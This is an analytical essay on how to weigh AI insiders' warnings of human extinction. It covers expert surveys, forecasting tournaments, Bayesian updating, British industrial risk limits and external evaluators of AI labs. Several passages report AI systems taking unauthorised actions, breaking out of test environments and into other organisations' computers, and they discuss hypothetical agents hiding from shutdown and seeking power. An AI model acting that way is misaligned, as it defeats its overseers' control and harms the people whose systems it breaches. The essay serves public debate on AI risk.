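Nobody can check an AI researcher's expectations about a system that doesn't exist yet in the way that Bethe's colleagues could check his calculations. Most readers also can't assess the technical arguments, so they have to judge the people who make them. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when supposed experts disagree: the arguments on each side, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests that might bias someone, and track record.

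Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions about it. A person can therefore be an expert on training AI models without being an expert on whether AI will kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks know a great deal about current models, but it is less clear how much that helps them predict human extinction.

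### Goldman's tests applied to AI staff

Anyone can check some parts of an expert's argument. Readers can see whether a company has published a plan, for example, even if they can't easily tell whether a training method will work on a much larger model. Goldman also thought a layperson could learn from watching experts debate, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than an opponent who doesn't. He warned that quickness and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since a coach can teach them to a witness. Worried researchers and sceptics have been answering each other for more than a decade, so comparing their replies doesn't produce a clear winner on AI.

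Agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is very reliable, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. AI staff aren't blind followers, but many of them have read the same essays and talk to the same people, so agreement among a hundred of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent witnesses.

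Credentials show that other experts consider someone competent, which means little if those experts don't know much themselves. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental-health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. Hubinger's job is good evidence that he understands alignment research, but no institution awards a qualification in forecasting extinction.

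Interests can distort even honest judgements. Goldman describes a 1999 comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI staff have interests that could bias them in either direction. Owning shares makes it painful to conclude that the work should stop, while an alignment researcher's career depends on alignment being a serious problem. Goldman was more worried about biases that a whole field shares, because outsiders can't discover them by asking a second expert.

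He thought track record might be the best test. A layperson today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day will know. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a layperson who understands no astronomy can still infer that the person making them has expertise.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, argues that methods like these won't reliably give a layperson a better-justified judgement. That pessimism seems right for the probability of extinction, but it is too strong for some of insiders' other public claims.

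### What insiders can see and what they have to guess

Hubinger's statement that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence is the best-supported part of the warnings. He was describing his own team's work, and a colleague who had such a plan could refute him by publishing it. Wang and Carlsmith, who have worked elsewhere in the field, said much the same.

Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expect more powerful models to help work out how to make later ones safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had repeated this idea shortly before Coxon's post. Some people might call this hope a plan. If it is one, Hubinger is best read as meaning that nobody yet knows whether it will work. The lack of a plan is dangerous only if superintelligence arrives before somebody finds one.

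Insiders' forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do are weaker evidence, but still useful. Staff see models months before the public does. On 28 August, according to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model that it called significantly more powerful than the best one it had released. Early access to such a model helps researchers predict what AI will be able to do next year, but it helps much less with predictions about 2036.

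A probability of extinction is the weakest evidence that insiders offer. Weather forecasters learn to give accurate probabilities because they find out every day whether it rained. Nobody has had such feedback on human extinction, and waiting for Hubinger's ten years to pass wouldn't provide much. Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving until 2036 if his 10% is right, and a 99% chance if a sceptic's 1% is right. Survival would be only 1.1 times as likely on the sceptic's estimate (99 ÷ 90), so it would hardly show which of them had judged the risk better.

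### What AI researchers elsewhere expect

The best-known figures from outside the laboratories come from the research group AI Impacts. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. A year later it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2,778 replies.

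Both surveys asked what probability people put on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The surveys gave different versions of the question to random groups of respondents:

| Survey | Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "future AI advances" | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
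| 2023 | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet respondents gave it the higher figure both times. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be due to chance, or to a specific story feeling more probable than a general one. The same gap appeared in the much larger 2023 sample, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

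Other changes of wording had even larger effects. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date moved to 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' median estimate of the risk from AI was 5% when they were asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they were shown examples of the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but their 5% could still depend heavily on how the question was asked.

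The 10% in the 2022 survey and Hubinger's figure, which Nolan described as close, are estimates of different things. The survey question had no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment as well as death, whereas Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans within ten years. The typical researcher in these surveys was much less worried than Hubinger is.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In 2022 a quarter of them put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at zero, and 48% put it at 10% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the alarm that followed the 2023 results, which many headlines had reduced to a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

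Only 15% of the people contacted for the 2023 survey took part, so critics suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%. But if people who have hardly considered the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may owe little to their expertise.

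Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers the worried side a better argument. Many of the AI experts surveyed knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and the least worried tended to know the least. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether learning these arguments makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

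None of this evidence is a survey of laboratory staff. AI Impacts surveyed published researchers, many of them at universities, and their answers are three years old. Grace ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. No laboratory appears to have released an anonymous poll of its own employees on extinction, although one would be inexpensive and would settle much of the argument about how many of them are afraid.

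### What skilled forecasters expect

In the summer and autumn of 2022, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, usually over a year or two. Participants made forecasts, argued in teams for months and won prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

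The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The middle 90% of individual answers on extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

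The organisers later checked the forecasts that could be scored by mid-2025. Across all subjects, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. But people who did well on the short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about extinction, so the check can't show which group to believe about that risk.

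Newer forecasts by people outside the laboratories are also low. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the mean forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. Even if all of that AI risk fell within the ten years Hubinger's estimate covers, his estimate would still be more than three times as high.

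### Who has been right so far

The 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular things, and some of those answers can now be checked easily. In late 2023, researchers estimated that AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, found by its AI agents, on 8 September 2026, Live Science reported. One early success doesn't refute a forecast that allowed for a wide range of dates, but the estimate was far off.

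People who expect AI to be dangerous have done better at predicting the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts by a group it describes, roughly, as junior AI professionals. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research.

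Kokotajlo has an even more striking record. In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI and more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year account of how AI might develop up to 2026. He correctly predicted that companies would spend huge sums on chatbots, and he got a good deal else right.

Insiders have also predicted advances too early. In March 2025 Amodei said AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which was too soon for the software industry as a whole. Newport remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That is hearsay about one unnamed person, but it shows why relying on successful forecasts is a problem, since people tend to remember the forecasters who were right and forget the rest.

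Critics often bring up OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, in case people used it for fake news, spam or impersonation. OpenAI released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei was among the researchers who built the model. The episode shows that people at a laboratory can overestimate how soon a model will do harm. However, OpenAI had presented its decision as a precaution and an experiment, not as a prediction of disaster, and nobody there had said GPT-2 might kill anyone.

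*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that fears about safety have dominated public discussion of AI at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. A repeated warning is a failed prediction only if it named a date that has passed, and most of these didn't, though it is natural to be less impressed each time. Coxon's warning does have a deadline, but because he said "could", he can claim to have been right whatever happens.

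### Why a good record on capability isn't enough

On the evidence so far, worried people deserve more trust than most sceptics about how fast AI will improve. That covers only part of the case for extinction, which one can write as a product:

risk = chance of superintelligence × chance that people lose control of it × chance that it then kills everyone

Each chance after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose an insider puts the chance of superintelligence at 80%, of losing control of it at 50%, and of the uncontrolled system causing mass death at 25%, which multiply to 10%. A sceptic puts them at 40%, 10% and 10%, which multiply to 0.4%. If progress then proves the insider right about superintelligence and the sceptic accepts the 80%, the sceptic's combined chance rises only to 0.8%, because nearly all of their disagreement was about the other two steps.

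The track record of AI forecasters so far is almost entirely in predicting AI capabilities. An engineer who correctly predicts a benchmark score has shown that she understands how models improve, but not that she understands power stations, epidemics, armies or how governments behave in an emergency. The probability of mass death depends on all of those, and other experts may know more about them than anyone at Anthropic does.

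### Who ends up in the room

People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs making it safe, so a safety team would be full of frightened people even if the danger were small. In early 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people working on the long-term risks of AI at organisations including OpenAI and DeepMind. Of the 44 who replied, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. A group of published researchers from other parts of the field would probably not have been so unanimous.

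Public events also attract people who are already worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard discussion how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the speakers began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey that supplied the question. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

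Being around other frightened people can then strengthen the fear. Staff who have the same friends and read the same things often hear arguments that AI is dangerous, usually from people they like. Colleagues who disagree have little reason to speak up. An engineer who thinks warnings of extinction are nonsense gains nothing by saying so in reply to a post that 150 million people have seen, and she might offend her manager.

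None of this makes the fear wrong. Doctors who treat lung disease are unusually worried about smoking, partly because people who care about lungs choose the work and partly because they see what smoking does. The most useful witnesses are those who changed their minds after seeing new evidence. Hinton is a good example. He had spent decades building neural networks before he decided they were dangerous, so the fear did not lead him into the field.

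Marks's claim that senior staff are more worried could be important, because senior staff see the most secret results. But hiring could also produce this pattern. Suppose a laboratory hired 100 people in 2021, 80 of whom were worried, and another 1,000 in 2025, 400 of whom were worried. If the early recruits hold the senior jobs by 2026, then 80% of senior staff are worried and only 40% of junior staff are, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind.

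Something like this is quite likely at Anthropic, because people worried about AI founded it and its early recruits joined when it had little else to offer them. Marks may also know the views of senior safety researchers better than those of senior engineers or sales staff. To test his claim, a company could compare people hired in the same year who are now at different ranks, or ask the same people before and after a promotion gave them more information. If their fear rose with access, Marks's remark would be strong evidence that the secret results are alarming. Until someone publishes such a comparison, his remark is an interesting report from one well-placed person.

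### Newport's case against superintelligence

The day after the Anthropic posts, Newport argued that the danger came from one kind of program, the agent, and not from AI in general getting harder to control. In an agent, ordinary software describes a goal to a language model, asks what to do next, carries out the answer and repeats. Millions of programmers use agents safely. They become hazardous when a company gives them hacking tools, removes the model's refusals, drops the checks on what the software may carry out, and leaves it running for days without supervision.

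Newport's follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, makes three claims, the first of which is that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence. He argues that nobody knows how to build it, that it may be impossible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He regards the idea that models will improve themselves until they become superintelligent as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s and that lets them avoid technical details.

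He also claims that believing in superintelligence is itself harmful, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Finally, he claims that all of this is avoidable. He argues that much of the most impressive AI, such as systems that predict protein shapes, has little to do with chatbots, so restraining two reckless companies wouldn't stop progress.

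Newport has no stake in a laboratory and explains the mechanism more clearly than most of the people he criticises. His account of reckless testing may well be right. But his central claim, that superintelligence is many innovations away, is itself a forecast, and his record on progress isn't reassuring. In August 2025 he wrote a *New Yorker* article headlined "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and AI has improved a great deal since then. The idea of self-improvement is old, but that doesn't count against it, since people talked about flying to the Moon long before anyone could.

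Several of his readers made similar objections. One wrote in September that models, which had scored under 2% on a hard reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 early in 2026, had now solved it. That claim was slightly premature. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Another reader replied that such benchmarks are self-contained puzzles and don't measure intelligence in general.

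A third objection came from a reader who accepted Newport's doubts about superintelligence but argued that extreme harm doesn't require it, because large groups of agents can attack banks or communications faster than people can repair them. Newport partly agrees, since he wrote that a lot of harm is possible without superintelligence. The argument is a reason to fear a disaster, but not extinction.

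### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on bottlenecks

More moderate sceptics accept that AI will keep improving quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it a transformative technology but think people and organisations will change too slowly for it to transform society as fast as its makers expect. For example, an AI might design a drug in a day, but the clinical trials would still take years.

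They think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics both wrongly assume that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They expect capable models to be widely available anyway, so they would rather prepare society for misuse and accidents than rely on making every model safe. They call this preparation resilience and consider it the most neglected defence.

They also question whether AI is close to automating AI research. Models have improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, but they see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents try to do research and write papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. The Navier–Stokes solution is consistent with this, because a computer can check a proof.

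If AI remains much better at work that a program can check than at other work, that weakens both the forecast of runaway self-improvement and the laboratories' hope that AI will solve alignment for them. No program can check whether a superintelligent system is aligned, so such an AI might improve models' capabilities faster than their safety.

Bottlenecks protect people mainly from AI that needs their cooperation. A hospital can refuse a new drug until the trials are over, but hackers don't need its permission to attack it. An AI that had escaped control, or somebody using AI to make a weapon, wouldn't wait for a regulator's approval. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that killing people on a huge scale also takes materials, equipment and time, and that defenders would have AI too. That is a good reason to think extinction would be harder to cause than it seems in a short story about superintelligence,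 but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of a pandemic or a long power cut.

Narayanan and Hubinger disagree less than they first seem to. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate species. By July, Narayanan (2026) was saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* that this framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, which is the break Hubinger fears. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, suggests that the normal-technology view is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be so but isn't an argument against the view.

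Goldman's test of interests also applies to these critics. Kapoor and colleagues used their November essay to announce a new nonprofit that will study bottlenecks, so they will have less to do if bottlenecks don't matter. This gives them a much smaller stake than a share in Anthropic would, but the same kind of bias as an alignment researcher has.

### What this year's incidents confirm

In 2026, AI systems from more than one developer took unauthorised actions, including breaking out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. These incidents confirm that capable models sometimes pursue tasks in ways their makers never intended, and that leading companies can fail to contain them. Insiders who say they can't yet reliably control what they build are therefore describing failures that have already happened.

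The incidents don't confirm that a model wanted power or meant to hurt anyone, or that people couldn't have stopped it once they noticed. They also arose under unusual conditions. Newport points out that OpenAI found no high-severity incidents when it scanned tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents at work. That is reassuring about today's everyday products, although the finding comes from the company that makes them.

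In the 2023 survey, 82% of researchers thought it likely that some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. They considered "take actions to attain power" the least likely of the eleven traits listed. This year's incidents are clear examples of the behaviour most researchers expected, and they came early. They are much weaker evidence about power-seeking, which most stories of extinction require.

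Hubinger's view and Newport's both predict break-ins by poorly supervised agents, so the break-ins are little help in deciding between them. Newport would find it harder to explain an agent that hid from the people trying to shut it down when no instruction had encouraged it to hide. If serious incidents became rarer as models became more capable, that would be evidence against Hubinger's view.

### Warnings from people with no shares to sell

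Some recent warnings come from institutions with no financial stake in Anthropic. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay saying that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

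An essay in *Qiushi* can't be a sales pitch for an American company, so it counts against the idea that all such fear is marketing. But the Party has other interests. It wants firm control over technology at home, and an international slowdown would restrain the American companies that are ahead. The essay's concerns are also unlikely to be fully independent, because Chinese officials can read the same incident reports and Western research as everyone else. Its author probably knew no more about the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic than any other outsider.

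## Turning the warnings into a probability and a response

Hubinger's post, the July letter and the *Qiushi* essay support the same conclusion, partly because their authors could read the same incident reports. A reader deciding how much to change their estimate has to count that shared evidence only once. The calculation has three steps: define the claim, choose a starting probability, and multiply its odds by a likelihood ratio. Nobody has measured the inputs, so every figure marked as assumed is an example for readers to replace with their own.

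### Fixing the claim

A probability of disaster needs an outcome, a deadline and an assumption about what people do in the meantime. Hubinger put the chance that all humans die within ten years of September 2026 at 10% or more. He didn't say what companies and governments would do in that time, so this section assumes they carry on much as they are.

Coxon and most of the headlines spoke of this decade, which is much shorter than ten years. The simplest way to convert the figure is to assume the same risk every year. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving ten years, then:

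risk within t years = 1 − 0.9^(t ÷ 10)

The risk comes to 3.4% by the end of 2029, about 3.3 years after Hubinger's post, and 4.4% by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years after it. So somebody who puts the ten-year risk at exactly 10% can think humanity has a better than 95% chance of getting through the decade.

The people who gave the warnings wouldn't spread the risk evenly. Hubinger fears the superintelligence that recursive self-improvement might produce, not present models, so on his view the risk stays low until such a system is close, then jumps. The share that falls in this decade depends on when the jump comes:

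| Assumed timing of the 10% | By the end of 2029 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk every year | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| No risk for two years, then the same every year | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Each of the first five years three times as risky as each of the last five | 5.1% | 6.6% |

Christiano's estimates are about losing control of AI rather than about deaths. He gave 4% for the first year and 15% for the first three, which means the yearly risk rises to nearly 6% in each of the second and third years, if nothing has gone wrong before then.

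### Updating on one warning

The prior is the probability the reader assigned before hearing the warning. This example uses a prior of 1% that AI will kill everyone by September 2036 if companies carry on as they are.

The likelihood ratio depends on how often researchers would give such a warning if the danger were real and how often they would if it were not. Suppose half of the researchers in a position like Hubinger's would give it if the world were heading for extinction, because they would see alarming signs at work. A tenth would give it even if the world were safe, because safety teams attract worried people. The warning is then five times as likely if the danger is real. A starting probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by five gives 5 to 99, or about 4.8%.

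Doubts about sincerity lower the ratio. Suppose a fifth of these researchers would post the warning whatever they believed, for attention or to help their employer, and the rest behave as before. Then 60% give the warning in the dangerous world (20% + 0.8 × 50%) and 28% in the safe world (20% + 0.8 × 10%). The ratio falls to 2.1, and the reader's probability is 2.1% instead of 4.8%. Perfect proof of sincerity, such as a large enough sacrifice, would bring it back to 4.8% but no higher because, as with the honest mechanic, being sincere doesn't improve a researcher's judgment.

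It is easy to lose track of what the result is a probability of. Some readers will prefer to ask whether Hubinger's 10% is about right. If they start at 1% and use the same ratio, they end with a 4.8% chance that he is right. To get the chance that everyone dies, they have to multiply again. Assume the risk is 0.1% if he is wrong:

(4.8% × 10%) + (95.2% × 0.1%) ≈ 0.6%

Anyone who mistook the 4.8% for the chance of extinction would overstate their own estimate about eight times.

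### When three witnesses count as one

Three independent warnings, each with a ratio of 5, multiply the odds by 125. A reader who began at 1% would then be at 56%, far above Hubinger's stated minimum. Such a large jump from three posts is a good reason to doubt that the warnings were independent.

Correlated testimony is agreement between witnesses who share sources, training or a social circle, and it counts for less than independent agreement. If all three researchers are repeating one confidential test result, the second and third posts add nothing, and the reader should stay at 4.8%. If the three together count as one and a half independent witnesses, the ratio is 5 to the power of 1.5, or about 11, and the reader ends at about 10%.

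Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all worked at Anthropic, and Hubinger and Marks wrote in support of Coxon. Counting the three as one and a half independent warnings is plausible, but it's a guess. The July letter's signatories come from competing firms, which makes them more independent, but they all signed the same text, and it didn't mention extinction.

The result also depends heavily on where the reader starts:

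| Assumed prior | One weak warning (ratio 2) | One good warning (ratio 5) | Three worth one and a half (ratio 11) | Three independent (ratio 125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 10% | 56% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 55% | 93% |

Two people can agree completely about how reliable a witness Hubinger is and still reach probabilities of 0.5% and 36%, because they started with different priors. More argument about Anthropic's motives won't resolve their disagreement. They would do better to compare the reasons for their priors, such as how likely each thinks superintelligence is in the next ten years.

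Double counting usually begins with the prior. Someone who took 1% from a survey of AI researchers, a prediction site or Hinton's interviews has already used the testimony of people who worry about AI. If they then multiply that figure by five because of Hinton's warning, they count him twice. A simple safeguard is to write down whose opinions the prior rests on and leave those people out of the update.

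The views of informed people who aren't worried also count, with ratios below 1. If a well-informed sceptic is half as likely to remain unconvinced if extinction is coming as they would be if it weren't, one such sceptic lowers 4.8% to 2.5%. A reader who starts at 1% can therefore reasonably end up anywhere from about 2% to 10% after September's warnings, but would have trouble justifying 50%.

### What regulators tolerate from other industries

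*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out how Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), approached such numbers. The approach grew out of a document on nuclear power stations that HSE first issued in 1988 because it thought the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that handle dangerous chemicals, divides risks into three regions. HSE treats the highest risks as unacceptable and the lowest as broadly acceptable. It tolerates a risk in between only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than that reduction was worth. For a member of the public, a risk is unacceptable above about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year and broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million.

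A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is about 0.1% over a decade. So even a sceptic who gives AI a 0.1% chance of killing everyone by 2036 puts each person's risk at HSE's upper limit. A reader who estimates 4.8% puts the risk at nearly 50 times the limit, and Hubinger's 10% is more than 100 times the limit.

Those limits are for the death of one person. HSE is stricter about accidents that kill many people, and regards one that could kill 50 or more as intolerable if its chance exceeds about 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes its solicitor's guidance that judgements should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go", of which extinction is the most extreme case.

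The comparison has a weakness because HSE's limits work only if somebody can estimate the risk. An engineer assessing a chemical plant has failure records for valves and pumps. Even then people get the estimate wrong, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Nobody has failure records for superintelligence, so we can't use HSE's limit to prove that AI is intolerably dangerous.

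Britain's regulation of major chemical sites shows that society expects the operator to prove its site is safe. The operator has to give the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) a report on what could go wrong and how bad it would be. HSE would be unlikely to accept a report that put the chance of killing the whole town between 0.1% and 10% from an operator who couldn't narrow it down.

### Whether the numbers are too soft to use

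Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use these estimates at all. They think none of the three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic works for extinction by AI. Insurers rely on records of similar events, but no past event is similar enough. Astronomers can calculate asteroid risk from physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which they say produces "feelings dressed up as numbers".

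In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low estimate, and that this estimate would be useless because the worry is about future technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good track record solves the problem. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1%. If the true chance of some disaster is one in a million, the second forecaster overstates it ten-thousandfold. Yet they calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts, scored by a common rule, to show reliably that she was worse.

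They also argue on principle that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to decide against restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the numbers is right, and it applies to the 4.8% as much as to Hubinger's 10%. Their conclusion about restrictions is less secure. One reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to their claim that restricting AI would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. The reader suggested that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Much of this dispute is about whether the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions, where Narayanan and Kapoor put it, or on whoever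 creates the hazard, where HSE puts it.

Another reader pointed out that a legislator needs to know how much a particular law would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Two legislators who both accept a p(doom) of 10% could disagree about a ban if one thinks it would halve the risk and the other thinks it would give the lead to somebody more reckless.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to show how much is unknown. In its example, three sides of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. The evidence for rolling a star is one-sixth, because one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is four-sixths, because the three hidden sides could have stars too. Someone who has to give a single probability might reasonably choose one-third, based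 on the visible sides, but that figure conceals how much they don't know.

A forecaster who puts extinction at 25% may likewise be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Or she may be 0.1% certain that it will, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Both give 25%, because in both a quarter of the evidence points to disaster. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Insiders who answered honestly would probably admit to a great deal of ignorance, which would weaken the case for drastic measures somewhat and strengthen the case for finding out more.

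### The cost of a false alarm

Slowing AI down could also cause deaths by delaying medical advances. Even if superintelligence would end all death, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If advanced AI would save a more modest million lives a year, a law that delayed it by one year would cause a million deaths. The law would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points.

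A reader who puts the total risk at 1% should support the law if it removes more than an eightieth of that risk. At 0.1%, the law would have to remove more than an eighth. At 0.01%, it would lead to more deaths than it prevented even if it removed the risk entirely. A rough estimate is often enough, because many people who disagree about the number will still agree on whether to support the law. If the law would make extinction more likely by favouring careless developers, no estimate of the danger could justify it.

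Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this kind of arithmetic can lead to extreme conclusions. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the possible loss is infinite. Someone who counts every person who might ever live can judge extinction so bad that any chance of preventing it outweighs everything else.

Counting only people now alive, as in the example of the delayed medicines, limits how large the loss can be. Requiring evidence for the remedy as well as the danger also helps. Nobody can know that a ban would cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point rather than raise it by the same amount, so such tiny effects shouldn't decide anything. A risk of 0.1% a decade is not Pascalian, since HSE acts on risks of that size in ordinary industry.

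### Checking instead of trusting

Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* imagines a neighbour who does chemistry at home and says his latest experiment might help cure cancer or might blow up the whole apartment building. The writer doubts that AI will kill everyone, but would call the police about such a neighbour even if the man might be lying, and thinks the public should react to AI companies the same way.

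As the story of the neighbour shows, a danger needn't be likely to justify calling the police. But the police in the story search the apartment before they take anything away. A search takes little effort, does little harm if the neighbour turns out to be harmless, and reveals more than an argument about his honesty. Investigating is therefore the best first response to a warning that may well be wrong.

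The nearest equivalent for AI is an outside evaluator with access to a company's unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies could decide which of that information METR published. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, METR could draw on five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

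In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These resemble the reports that chemical companies send to HSE, except that OpenAI doesn't need a regulator to accept them. *Managing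 frontier AI risk*, also from November, says a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

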